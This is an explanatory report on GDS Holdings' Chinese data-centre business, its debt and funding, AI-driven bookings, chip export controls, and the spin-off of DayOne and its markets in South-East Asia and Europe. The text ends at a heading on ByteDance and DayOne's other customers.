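# GDS Holdings and DayOne: Chinese Data-Centre Capacity and Offshore AI Compute

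## What is GDS Holdings, and how does it earn and borrow money?

GDS Holdings (万国数据) is a Shanghai company that builds data centres in mainland China and leases them to technology firms. Most of its tenants are hyperscalers, the cloud and internet companies that take data-centre capacity in large blocks. DayOne used to be its international arm but is now a separate company based in Singapore, and GDS keeps a minority stake in it. DayOne's largest customer is reportedly ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

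People who study AI policy follow GDS because its order book is one of the few public records of how much data-centre space Chinese firms want for AI in China. They follow DayOne because its data centres may give Chinese firms access to American chips that they cannot freely buy for use in China.

That difference comes from US law. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring a licence to sell the most capable AI chips to China. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese buyers, and a year later BIS tightened the limits to cover those too. The US government has changed the limits several times since, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. The controls affect GDS indirectly, by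 limiting which chips its tenants can obtain for its data centres, because leasing floor space and power in Shanghai doesn't count as selling chips.

### From land to rent

GDS runs wholesale data centres. A tenant leases a whole hall or building, with its power and cooling, and installs its own servers. To build a data centre, GDS first needs land with a grid connection. The industry usually measures capacity in megawatts (MW), the electrical power that a site can deliver to tenants' equipment. According to Roadshowing's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call, GDS had secured about 900 MW of powered land for AI demand.

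Next GDS looks for a tenant, preferably before it builds. At the end of June 2026, customers had contracted for 89.2% of the floor area under construction, according to GDS Holdings' *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The contract lets GDS borrow the money to build. The building enters service once it passes its tests. The tenant then installs equipment in stages, and GDS bills for the space as the tenant takes it up. GDS therefore reports bookings (what customers have contracted for) separately from move-in (what they use and pay for).

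GDS had contracts for 784,802 square metres at the end of June 2026, but customers were using and paying for only 542,236. Of the remaining 243,000 or so, about 152,000 was still under construction. The other 91,000 was finished but not yet earning rent.

Delays in tenants moving in cost more here than in most property businesses. GDS Holdings notes that depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear and ageing of a building and its equipment, begins in full as soon as a data centre enters service, but high utilisation usually takes several years. GDS also owes interest on the construction loans before tenants move in. A new hall can therefore push GDS into a loss even when all its space is under contract.

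The chips normally belong to the tenant. In a US prospectus, also published in Hong Kong as an *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2021), GDS defines its floor area as the computer rooms where customers "house, power and cool their computer systems and networking equipment". GDS owns or leases the building and supplies the electricity and cooling. It has no say in which chips the tenant buys and does not bear the loss if they become obsolete.

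GDS's gross margin fell from 23.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 21.5% in the second quarter of 2026. The company attributed the decline mainly to utility costs, which took a larger share of revenue.

### Founder, listings and control

William Huang founded GDS and is still its chairman and chief executive. Sources disagree on whether the company dates from 2001 or 2006. The business started in 2001, and the Cayman Islands company that now heads the group was formed in December 2006. In its August 2026 results, GDS Holdings claimed a 26-year record of service, which implies a start within a year of 2001.

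GDS listed on Nasdaq in November 2016 at $10 per American depositary share (ADS), a US-traded certificate that represents eight ordinary GDS shares. It added a Hong Kong listing in November 2020. Its largest shareholder for most of this period was STT GDC, the data-centre business of Singapore's ST Telemedia, which held about a third of the shares in the early 2020s. Sio Tat Hiang and Bruno Lopez, who both made their careers in the ST Telemedia group, were still on the GDS board in August 2026.

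Huang owns far less than that but has more power over the board. His Class B shares carry one vote each on most questions, like other shares. According to GDS Holdings' 2021 prospectus, they carry 20 votes each on the election of a simple majority of the directors and on any change to the company's articles that would harm Class B holders. Class B holders also nominate five directors, one short of a majority. An outside investor with a bigger stake than Huang's would still find it very hard to replace the board against his wishes.

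### The Blue Orca allegations

On 31 July 2018 Blue Orca Capital, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices and publishes its reasons, accused GDS of fraud. Blue Orca alleged that GDS had overstated the prices it paid for data centres bought from other companies, and that the difference had gone to people close to management. It also alleged that some sites were emptier than GDS reported. Blue Orca argued that these problems, combined with GDS's heavy debt, made the shares worthless, and they fell 37% that day.

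GDS denied the allegations and published a detailed reply the following month. Shareholders sued in the United States, and a federal court later dismissed their case. GDS did not restate its accounts. The court decided only whether the plaintiffs had a case they could bring, so the dismissal does not show that each of Blue Orca's observations was mistaken. But Blue Orca's central prediction failed. Large tenants kept signing contracts and lenders kept lending, and according to GDS, the ADS closed at $110.86 on 2 February 2021.

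### The fall of 2021 to 2023

By the end of 2023, GDS's ADS traded below $10, down more than 90% in under three years. Beijing's campaign against the large internet companies and then the Covid lockdowns of 2022 made GDS's main tenants slow to fill space they had already contracted for. GDS had borrowed to build that space, so interest and depreciation continued while the rent was delayed.

A steep rise in American interest rates also hurt GDS, even though Chinese lending rates did not rise in these years. It made dollar bonds and new shares a much more expensive way for GDS to raise money. It also lowered the price that investors would pay for profits far in the future, which were most of what GDS had to offer.

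The recovery shows in the burden of interest. In 2024 net interest took 38% of adjusted EBITDA, which is roughly the cash profit from operations before interest, tax and depreciation. It took 30% in 2025, on the figures in GDS Holdings' *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), and 26% in the second quarter of 2026. Earnings had grown and loans had become cheaper. The debt itself has hardly moved lately:

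| RMB billion | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term debt | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Long-term debt | 42.6 | 36.9 |
| Cash | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Debt minus cash | 31.9 | 31.2 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 5.4 (full year) | 5.6 (second quarter times four) |
| Debt minus cash, as a multiple of adjusted EBITDA | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Nearly six years of operating earnings is a lot of debt for an ordinary company. Data-centre landlords often carry this much, on the argument that long contracts with large tenants make their income predictable. GDS's short-term debt jumped in the first half of 2026 mainly because RMB4.2 billion of convertible bonds were reclassified as short-term. GDS had enough cash to cover all its short-term debt, but using that cash for repayment would leave less for building data halls.

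GDS reported net income of RMB959 million for 2025, after a loss on continuing operations in 2024. The 2025 figure includes a gain of RMB2,364 million on subsidiaries that left the group and RMB716 million from companies in which GDS holds a minority stake. It also includes a write-down of RMB1,561 million on data centres in leased properties, where rents had fallen but GDS's own lease terms were fixed. Without these three items, and ignoring tax, GDS would have lost about RMB560 million.

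### Selling finished buildings: the C-REIT

Most of the RMB2,364 million gain came from a new way of raising money. In 2025, GDS launched a C-REIT on the Shanghai exchange, which is a fund listed in mainland China that owns income-producing infrastructure. GDS had earlier sold buildings through an asset-backed security, which pays investors out of a property's income.

At the launch, for example, the fund sold units to investors and used the money to buy a GDS subsidiary that held a finished data centre, full enough to earn steady rent. Quartr's *GDS (GDS) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025) gives the deal's enterprise value, which includes debt, as RMB2,400 million. Chinese rules require the seller to buy at least a fifth of the units, or RMB480 million if the units were worth the full amount. GDS could therefore raise at most RMB1,920 million from other investors, before tax and any debt on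 the building. It first expected to spend about RMB9,000 million on construction in 2026, so one such sale could pay for roughly a fifth of that.

GDS still operates the site, but it no longer controls the subsidiary, so it stops counting the subsidiary's revenue and debt as its own. This is called deconsolidation. GDS then reports less debt, but most of the rent from a good building goes to the fund's investors.

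By mid-November 2025 the fund's units traded 45.8% above their issue price, according to the *GDS Holdings Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. A high unit price lets GDS sell the next building on better terms. Roadshowing reports a plan to add further assets to the fund, with an enterprise value of RMB4 to 6 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 GDS's tax charge rose from RMB65 million to RMB214 million, mainly because it had moved a subsidiary within the group to prepare for the possible sale. The fund's investors want buildings that already earn rent, so a slow move-in delays both the rent and the sale of the building.

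### Paying for 2026

GDS has changed its spending forecast twice this year. In March it expected to spend about RMB9 billion on construction and equipment. In August it raised the figure to RMB10 billion as AI demand lifted bookings. On 25 November it cut the figure to RMB8.5 billion without scaling back the work. Sean (2026) explains in *GDS Q3 2026*, a newsletter analysis of the results and the earnings call, that the new figure counts only cash paid during the year. The work done in 2026 will come to about RMB12 billion, and GDS will pay suppliers the other RMB3.5 billion later.

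On paper, GDS can cover the RMB8.5 billion with this year's earnings and money it raised early in the year. In August it forecast adjusted EBITDA of RMB5.9 to 6.1 billion for the year. Interest at the second-quarter rate would take about RMB1.5 billion, leaving about RMB4.5 billion before tax and a shortfall of about RMB4 billion. Early in the year GDS had raised $685 million, or about RMB4.6 billion, by issuing preferred shares to the Chinese investor Huatai and selling DayOne shares. New bank loans help it repay debts that fall due, and GDS arranged or refinanced RMB4.9 billion of these loans in the second quarter alone.

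GDS has postponed paying its suppliers the RMB3.5 billion but still owes it. The company had 191,930 square metres under construction at the end of September, Sean reports, more than two and a half times as much as a year earlier, and customers had contracted for 91.3% of it. Customers take about 12 months on average to move in and pay in full, so many of the suppliers' bills will come due before the new halls earn their full income. Another sale to the C-REIT, expected in early 2027, would help GDS pay them.

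GDS's third-quarter revenue rose 10.1% to RMB3.18 billion, but it made a net loss of RMB5.5 million for ordinary shareholders, against a profit of RMB712 million a year earlier, according to 中金在线's *万国数据-SW(09698.HK)第三季度归母净亏损为550万元 同比由盈转亏* (2026). The earlier profit included a gain on the sale GDS made when it launched the C-REIT, so the operating figures are a better guide. Adjusted EBITDA grew only 3%, and its margin fell 3.1 percentage points to 43.4%, according to a summary of research by the Japanese broker Daiwa in 中金在线's *大行评级｜大和：下调万国数据目标价至20港元，重申“买入”评级* (2026).

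By then the share price had fallen hard for a second time. GDS's Hong Kong shares had lost nearly 60% since January, according to METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026). In New York the ADS stood at $12.46 around the time of the results, down from a 12-month high of $49, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GDS Holdings (GDS) Stock Price, News & Analysis*. Indebted data-centre operators and firms that rent out AI chips also fell, losing 47% between 6 October and 6 November as credit tightened, according to Insider Monkey's *GDS Holdings Boasts Record Bookings but Faces Geopolitical Pressure*. Daiwa cut its price target to HK$20 per ordinary share, or about $20 per ADS, but still advised clients to buy.

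In March GDS Holdings valued its remaining stake in DayOne at $11.18 per ADS, using the price that DayOne's newest investors had paid. At November's price of $12.46 per ADS, that left $1.28 for the whole Chinese business after its debts. Either investors thought that business was worth very little, or they no longer believed the valuation of DayOne. The fall in GDS's share price also closes off share sales as a source of money for construction. Huatai's preferred shares convert at about $54 per ADS, and new shares sold at November's price would bring in less than a quarter of that.

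## What is AI demand doing to GDS's data centres in China?

Because of AI demand, customers are booking capacity in GDS's data centres much faster than they are moving in. They booked 470 MW in the first half of 2026, but net move-in was only 145 MW, according to GDS's August 2026 earnings call. Bookings were about 210 MW in the first quarter and 260 MW in the second. On the November 2025 call, management said it expected nearly 300 MW of bookings for the whole of 2025.

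About half of that 2025 total came from one 152 MW order in the first quarter. The contract gave GDS six months to finish two data centres, one in Langfang near Beijing and one in Changshu near Shanghai, according to Mingtiandi's *China's GDS Narrows Q2 Loss as Data Centre Rollout Gathers Steam*.

In August 2026 GDS doubled its bookings target for the year from 500 MW to 1,000 MW, which left 530 MW to sign in the second half. Contracted space under construction grew from about 152,000 to 175,000 square metres in the third quarter, so GDS must have signed at least 23,000 square metres. That is around 90 MW if the new orders need as much power per square metre as second-quarter orders did. The total is probably higher, because halls that GDS finished during the quarter were no longer counted as under construction.

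Customers are ordering more power per square metre. At the end of June they had contracted for 2,047 MW, according to Quartr's *GDS (GDS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). GDS put its backlog, the capacity that customers have booked but do not yet pay for, at 757 MW. The remaining 1,290 MW or so was in use, at about 2.4 kilowatts per square metre. The backlog averaged 3.1 kilowatts per square metre, and the second quarter's orders about 4. The backlog made up 37% of contracted power but 31% of contracted floor area.

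### Customers, reservations and land

Huang said in August that GDS had won significant business from each of its three largest hyperscale customers. He did not name them, but analysts usually assume they are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. He also mentioned "emerging AI leaders", but GDS had only begun building relationships with them, and most new business still came from a few hyperscalers.

ByteDance is the most important customer for landlords like GDS. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's finished data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of that space. The study puts the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. All three spent more cash than they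 brought in. They have large reserves but cannot keep doubling their spending this way for long, and GDS has few other customers of their size.

Customers also ask GDS to hold land and power next to the halls they have booked, and by August they had reserved 600 MW. A reservation is made in the same document as a booking but doesn't oblige the customer to pay. Huang said customers had taken up every reservation that came due over the previous 12 to 18 months. That is a good record, but it covers only a period of rising demand.

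In November 2025, GDS's roughly 900 MW of powered land was in its Tier 1 markets, the areas around China's largest cities. Management thought this was not enough, according to the *GDS Holdings Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. GDS said the total had reached nearly 4 GW by its first-quarter call of 2026. In August, around 3 GW of developable capacity was still neither booked nor reserved, nearly all of it in new markets far from the big cities.

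Much of the newer land does not yet have a right to electricity. The government grants a site its power quota as GDS obtains customer commitments. Huang said applications go first to the city government, then to the provincial branch of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and finally to the national commission. He said officials had become selective and favoured market leaders. If he is right, the quota system protects GDS from smaller rivals, but it also leaves the company far from turning all 3 GW of land into working data centres.

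Record demand has not raised rents. GDS expects its monthly revenue per square metre to be 3% lower in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and to fall by a similar amount in 2027. Rents are lower in new markets, and GDS needs about another 18 months to bring old contracts down to current prices. Huang said prices for new contracts are now stable.

### How chips hold up move-in

A GDS booking is a take-or-pay commitment, so the customer must pay for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. The contract sets a delivery date, up to four quarters after the booking, by which GDS must have the hall ready. The customer then moves in over a period that varies by contract but is usually 12 months. In its forecasts, GDS assumes that customers move in at an even pace over 12 months.

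Construction rarely causes delays. Everlyn and colleagues found that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data centre in under a year. But a tenant cannot fill an AI hall without AI chips. On the August call, an analyst asked Daniel Newman, GDS's chief financial officer, whether take-or-pay terms would protect revenue if a customer's chips came late. Newman replied that the delivery date was fixed and that customers could move in faster or slower than forecast, though he did not expect a large difference.

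A six-month delay to the whole move-in for a 100 MW order would cost GDS about RMB110 million of adjusted EBITDA. GDS expects its backlog to earn about RMB2.2 million per megawatt a year, so the order would earn about RMB220 million a year once full. Take-or-pay terms limit the loss only from the date when the contract requires full payment.

A chip shortage can still reduce the capacity GDS's customers move into more than a year later. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China, and sales stopped. GDS's bookings that quarter came mainly from ordinary internet and cloud work, and AI demand was soft because customers were unsure of chip supply, according to a summary of GDS's second-quarter 2025 call. Bookings stayed lower for the rest of the year. Those orders are now reaching move-in, which is why GDS forecast only 90 MW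 of move-ins for the second half of 2026. It expects the 2027 total to be more than double that of 2026, with most of it coming in the second half of the year. 虎嗅网's *订单跑在收入前，透过万国数据看数据中心的真相* (2026) puts the usual wait from order to revenue at 12 to 24 months.

Later decisions on Nvidia's chips made less difference to GDS, because a landlord planning a data hall for 2027 could not rely on either the US or the Chinese government to allow the trade. The US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then pressed companies not to buy the chips. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the faster H200, and BIS began to consider licences case by case in January 2026. Chinese customs officers reportedly held up shipments the same month.

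Huang's public statements followed the supply of Chinese chips instead. In August 2025 he described AI as an opportunity for the second half of that year. By November about 65% of the year's bookings were for AI. On GDS's fourth-quarter call in March 2026, he said that "AI in China has really taken off" and called domestic chips a key enabler. Huang has said that GDS's outlook for 2026 assumed tenants would use domestic chips and treated imports as a possible gain. In August 2026 he acknowledged that domestic supply had taken a couple of quarters to improve, but he thought it was catching up.

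Huang has an obvious interest in sounding confident, so the binding bookings are better evidence than his remarks. Chinese chipmakers' sales also give him some support. Revenue at Moore Threads, a Beijing AI chip designer, grew 147% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). But Moore Threads is much smaller than Huawei, the main domestic supplier, and its revenue does not show how many chips reached GDS's tenants.

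Memory chips are another constraint, because AI servers need a lot of memory. Third-quarter revenue at CXMT, China's leading memory maker, was about seven times that of a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). CXMT attributed the rise to higher output and higher prices in a shortage that began in 2025. The shortage makes servers more expensive for GDS's tenants even when they can get the processors.

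Part of GDS's demand does not depend on AI chips. Asked about the split of move-in between GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and ordinary CPUs, Huang guessed "around 50-50", with GPUs slightly ahead in 2027. GDS has no detailed figures on the split. Huang also did not divide demand between training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users.

Dependence on Chinese chips may even increase demand for data-centre space. These chips generally do less computing per unit of electricity than Nvidia's best, so a tenant that uses them needs more megawatts for the same work.

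### Do China's AI data centres stand idle?

Press reports in 2025 described a glut, with as much as 80% of new AI computing capacity unused by some estimates. Everlyn and colleagues tested the common view that the industry's data centres are empty by tracking more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators. They found more than 24 GW of capacity in China, compared with 56 GW in the United States. About 20 GW more had construction dates. Earlier estimates of China's capacity had varied by a factor of 15.

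A count of buildings shows how much capacity exists, but not how much of it is in use. Everlyn and colleagues agree that vacancy is high, but they say there is also a shortage of AI capacity. Both can be true because people use "idle" to describe several different problems.

Chinese operators built many of their older data centres for many small tenants with low-power equipment. AI has pushed the power of a single rack, the cabinet that holds servers, above 20 kilowatts, 虎嗅网 reports. For example, an old hall with 1,000 racks and enough power for 5 kilowatts each could power only 250 racks at 20 kilowatts, so three-quarters of its rack positions would stay empty. The cooling would probably be inadequate even before the power ran out, since equipment this dense often needs liquid cooling. An AI company may therefore find no suitable space in a city with plenty of vacant halls.

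GDS Holdings reported that at the end of June 2026 customers had contracted for 92.4% of its floor area in service, which left only about 52,000 square metres uncontracted.

**Booked but unused halls** are a bigger issue for GDS. In June, customers were using 79.2% of the area in service and had booked but not yet moved into another 13.2%. Utilisation reached 81.2% at the end of September, up from 74.4% a year earlier, according to Sean. Newman expects it to fall back into the 70s as new halls open. A hall that opens fully booked counts as unused until the customer moves in, so such a fall would not mean that tenants were leaving.

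**Idle chips.** GDS's figures cannot show whether its tenants' chips are idle, because GDS counts space as utilised once a tenant takes it up, however little the servers are used. Many of the reports of idle chips concerned computing centres that local governments and newcomers to the industry built in 2023 and 2024, often without a customer. GDS's tenants, by contrast, run large AI and cloud services of their own. They would probably not sign binding contracts for hundreds of megawatts if much of their existing equipment stood unused, although they could be overestimating future demand.

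A data centre in a remote province has cheap land and power but may be badly sited, without good network links or customers nearby. GDS is more exposed to this risk than it used to be. The Bamboo Works reported that about half of its bookings in the first half of 2026 were in new markets, including Ulanqab and Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Shaoguan in Guangdong. GDS builds there only once it has customer commitments, so the halls are fairly safe, but its 3 GW of uncommitted land is at risk.

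Distance from big cities may matter less than the usual account suggests. iTiger's *AI Boom Fuels GDS-SW's Rapid Expansion* assigns real-time inference to GDS's sites near big cities and large-scale training to the remote ones, but Huang said in August that the new markets would host both. Latency should not prevent this in a place like Ulanqab. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it takes about 4 milliseconds to go 400 kilometres and back, and Ulanqab is less than 400 kilometres from Beijing in a straight line. A chatbot user would not notice that delay, though a securities trader might.

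### How government policy steers location and design

GDS's move inland follows state policy as well as cheap power. In 2022 Beijing launched East Data West Computing, a programme to shift data processing from the crowded eastern cities towards provinces with more land and energy. It designated eight national hubs and, within them, ten clusters for large data centres. The clusters include Horinger, Shaoguan in the south-east, and Zhongwei in Ningxia, where GDS is negotiating with customers for its next new campus.

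The government also limits how much electricity a data centre may waste. It measures this by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity went to the computers. A July 2024 government plan set a maximum PUE of 1.25 for new large data centres and 1.2 for projects in the national hubs.

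A site whose computers draw a constant 100 MW uses 150 MW in total at a PUE of 1.5, and 120 MW at 1.2. Over a year, the 30 MW difference comes to about 263 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost RMB105 million at an illustrative price of RMB0.4 per kilowatt-hour. The saving matters even more where a site has a fixed amount of power. With 120 MW in total, a landlord could supply 100 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.2 but only 80 MW at 1.5. Inner Mongolia's long winters help lower PUE because operators can use outside air for much of the cooling.

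The same 2024 plan called for new data centres in the national hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. GDS can buy renewable power through the grid or connect a site directly to wind and solar farms. 虎嗅网 reports that GDS plans to invest more than RMB30 billion over five years in gigawatt-scale clusters with direct connections. These sites will still need the grid or storage, because AI servers run day and night while wind and solar output varies.

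Data law helps keep some of this work in the country. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators of critical systems, such as banks and power companies, to store personal information and important data in mainland China unless they pass a security review. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021, made other firms subject to controls on data exports. Regulators relaxed some requirements in March 2024, mainly for smaller or routine transfers.

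These laws let Chinese companies do some of their computing abroad. A company can train a model abroad on public text far more easily than it can move a Chinese bank's customer records there. The work that must stay in China gives GDS a base of demand that data centres abroad cannot easily take.

### VNET and Chindata

Beijing-based VNET is GDS's closest listed rival. It leases wholesale data centres to large technology firms but also has an older retail business with thousands of smaller customers. Its wholesale sites include campuses around Beijing and in Ulanqab, so the two companies often compete for the same orders.

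| | GDS | VNET |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | RMB3.18 billion | RMB2.96 billion |
| Revenue growth on a year earlier | 10.1% | 14.8% |
| Utilisation, end of September 2026 | 81.2% of floor area | 71% of wholesale MW |
| Bookings, first half of 2026 | 470 MW | about 830 MW |

VNET's revenue figures come from Telecompaper's *Vnet revenues jump nearly 15% in Q3*. Its utilisation is calculated from Sean's figures of 1,127 MW in service and 797 MW in use. Everlyn and colleagues put the two companies' combined first-half bookings at 1.3 GW, and subtracting GDS's 470 MW leaves about 830 MW for VNET.

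GDS is still a larger wholesale landlord than VNET, with about 1,290 MW in use at the end of June. But VNET signed nearly twice as much new business in the first half, so GDS's record bookings do not show that it is gaining share from VNET. VNET's lower utilisation is weak evidence of poor demand, because VNET measures utilisation by power and GDS by floor area, and because an operator that opens halls quickly has more of them waiting for tenants.

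Chindata is not in the table because it stopped publishing quarterly results after the American investment firm Bain Capital took it private in December 2023. In September 2025 Bain agreed to sell the Chinese business to a group led by the manufacturer Dongyangguang for RMB28 billion. Well before GDS turned to remote sites, Chindata built large campuses in Hebei and Shanxi, where land and power are cheaper but Beijing is still within reach. In its last years as a listed company it earned more than four-fifths of its revenue from ByteDance.

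The listed landlords are also a limited sample of the market. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that GDS and VNET together won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. State telecoms carriers still own about a third of national capacity, and several large private landlords have never listed. GDS's bookings can therefore show that demand has risen sharply, but a quarterly change in them may only mean that a hyperscaler has chosen a different landlord.

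## How did DayOne separate from GDS, and who are its customers?

DayOne began as GDS's attempt to follow its Chinese tenants abroad. In 2021 GDS bought land in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, according to DayOne's *About Us*. ByteDance had become a GDS customer in 2020, and its TikTok business was growing fast outside China. Spending on TikTok Shop in South-East Asia more than quadrupled in 2022 to $4.4 billion, according to 金融界's *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (2026).

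In May 2022 GDS set up a Cayman Islands company, soon known as GDS International, to own its data centres outside mainland China. It ran the business from Singapore.

### How GDS gave up control

The new business needed a lot of money after GDS's share price had collapsed, so in 2024 GDS International sold new shares to outside investors. It raised $1.9 billion in two rounds, Series A and Series B. The sales reduced GDS's stake to about 52.7% after Series A, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), and to 35.6% after Series B closed on 31 December 2024.

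Sources differ on the size of DayOne's Series B. Maples Group, which gave DayOne legal advice on the round, puts it at $1 billion in *迈普思集团为 DayOne Data Centres Limited的 10亿美元 B轮融资提供法律咨询服务* (2025). Reuters' *Data centre operator DayOne aims to raise over $1 billion, sources say* (2025) gives $1.2 billion, which fits the change in GDS's stake better. That stake fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, which means the new shares made up about 32% of the company. If investors paid $1.2 billion for them, DayOne was worth about $3.7 billion and GDS's stake about $1.3 billion, the same value GDS reported at the time.

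After Series B, GDS could no longer appoint a majority of GDS International's directors, so it deconsolidated the business. GDS International took the name DayOne on 1 January 2025. *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS’ Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026) reports that analysts saw the new name as a way to distance the company from its Chinese parent before a listing.

DayOne (2026) announced the first $2 billion of its Series C on 5 January. 智东西 dates $1.3 billion of the round to 2025, so some investors may have paid before the announcement. The round closed in June 2026 at $4.5 billion.

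According to GDS, it also sold $385 million of its shares back to DayOne in January 2026 at the Series C price, nearly 6.5 times what it had paid. The sale recovered about 95% of the money GDS had put into DayOne. GDS's remaining shares were worth over $2.2 billion at the same price, so it had sold only about 15% of its stake.

| | GDS's stake in DayOne |
|---|---|
| After Series A, 2024 | about 52.7% |
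| After Series B, end of 2024 | 35.6% |
| Late April 2026, after the buyback | about 19.9% |
| October 2026 | 19.4% |

The $2.2 billion valuation may be too high. Series C investors bought preferred shares, whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. GDS sold back ordinary shares, and if its remaining shares are also ordinary, they are probably worth somewhat less than the Series C price. The difference would normally disappear if DayOne listed, because preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares at that point.

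### How independent is DayOne?

GDS is now narrowly DayOne's third-largest shareholder. 金融界 reports that the New York investment firm Coatue and the Asian investment firm Hillhouse each hold 19.5%. Other investors include SoftBank's Vision Fund, the Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund.

The separation is less clear among the two companies' leaders. Sacra's *DayOne* lists DayOne's chief executive as Jamie Khoo, who was previously chief operating officer of GDS. A photo caption in Cole's June 2026 article describes William Huang as chairman of both DayOne and GDS. A caption is weak evidence, but if it is right, GDS's founder still chairs DayOne's board, which GDS cannot control. In May, DayOne added a director from outside GDS, Nicolas Aguzin, who ran Hong Kong's stock exchange operator from 2021 to 2024 (DayOne, 2026).

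DayOne has also ended an arrangement under which GDS provided customer support. 智东西 reports that DayOne named the cost of settling that arrangement as one of the main reasons its losses grew. GDS had presumably been helping DayOne with tenants that GDS already served in China. If so, DayOne now has to manage those relationships itself.

### Johor, Batam and Singapore

DayOne's main market is SIJORI, the region comprising Singapore, Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands, which include Batam. Singapore has the network connections, Johor has cheaper land and power, and Batam has more room to expand. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 50 kilometres through optical fibre and back, so servers in Johor can serve users in Singapore almost as quickly as servers in Singapore could. DayOne says it has about 33% of the region's data-centre market by booked capacity.

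Singapore has little room for data centres. Its government stopped approving new ones in 2019 because of the land and electricity they used, and cautiously reopened applications in 2022. GDS was one of four operators to win capacity there in 2023. DayOne is building a data centre of about 20 MW in Jurong East.

Johor gained from Singapore's restrictions. *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, lists ByteDance and Microsoft among the companies spending billions of dollars on data centres in the state. DayOne has two campuses there, in Nusajaya Tech Park and Kempas Tech Park. In June 2026 it agreed to buy another 65 acres near the Nusajaya campus for RM398 million ($96 million), according to Baxtel's *Data Center News*. It has also signed a conditional agreement to buy 32 hectares outside Kuala Lumpur for RM618 million, according to The Star's *DayOne’s next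 move in focus* (2026).

Malaysia supplied 87% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 81.5% in 2025. DayOne has committed to invest more than RM28 billion there by the end of 2026, Cole reports. ByteDance also rents data-centre capacity from other companies in Johor. It was the first major tenant at a Bridge Data Centres campus that opened there in 2022, according to Mingtiandi's *ByteDance Eyes $2.4B Investment in Malaysia Data Centres, AI Hub*. Bridge was then the overseas arm of Chindata, GDS's rival in China.

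Power and water could limit Johor's data-centre boom. Malaysia's new electricity tariffs raised prices for data centres in July 2025. DayOne generally passes electricity costs on to its customers, so higher tariffs affect its profits mainly by making Johor less attractive to tenants.

Many data centres in hot climates also cool their equipment by evaporating water. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common industry estimate, 100 MW of computers running constantly would use about 4.3 million litres a day. In late 2025, Johor's government said it would stop approving the types of data centre that use the most water.

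In Batam, DayOne is developing a 72 MW campus with Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund. It also plans a 360 MW AI campus there with Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company backed by Nvidia. Firmus intends to install at least 170,000 advanced chips at the AI campus, and Meta is the main tenant, according to 金融界. Firmus cancelled its stock market listing in October 2026, which may make the campus harder to finance.

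### From Thailand to Finland

DayOne entered Thailand in 2024 with a planned investment of $1 billion. It is building a campus in Chonburi, south-east of Bangkok, and intends to expand it to 300 MW, according to Baxtel's *DayOne NTP B*. It chose its sites in Hong Kong and Japan through a similar search for markets near its existing business. In November 2026 it borrowed HK$1.86 billion (about $237 million) to refinance and expand a Hong Kong project. In Japan it has announced a 40 MW campus in Tokyo and also lists the southern island of Kyushu among its markets.

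The Finnish sites are more directly linked to TikTok. TikTok has promised European regulators to store European users' data locally, and it plans data centres in Kouvola and Lahti. DayOne is developing 281 MW in the same two towns, and customers have booked all of it. DayOne has invested in the Kouvola project with another developer, Hyperco, and the building there is due to serve ByteDance, according to BeBeez.

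The Lahti campus will cost €1.2 billion, or €10 million per megawatt, and have a capacity of 120 MW, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center startup DayOne closes $2B+ funding round* (2026). To help pay for the Finnish sites, DayOne arranged to borrow €500 million from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield and a sovereign investor, and can double the amount if both sides agree (DayOne, 2025). DayOne has early plans for a third Finnish campus near Helsinki. Its newest market is Spain, where it has chosen Zaragoza.

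Across all its markets, DayOne had about 962 MW in service and 1,328 MW under construction in September 2026, according to 智东西. The total, 2.29 GW, is almost the same as the 2.3 GW that customers had booked, so DayOne seems to build very little without a tenant. It also counts about 2.3 GW of sites and power that customers have not booked.

DayOne's customer commitments grew from about 1 GW in January, according to Mingtiandi, to more than 1.5 GW in June. By September they had exceeded the 2,047 MW that GDS had under contract in mainland China at the end of June. DayOne aims to have 2.3 GW operating within two years, according to ServerNews' *DayOne в ходе подготовки к IPO объявила о планаха более чем вдвое* (2026).

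### ByteDance and the other customers

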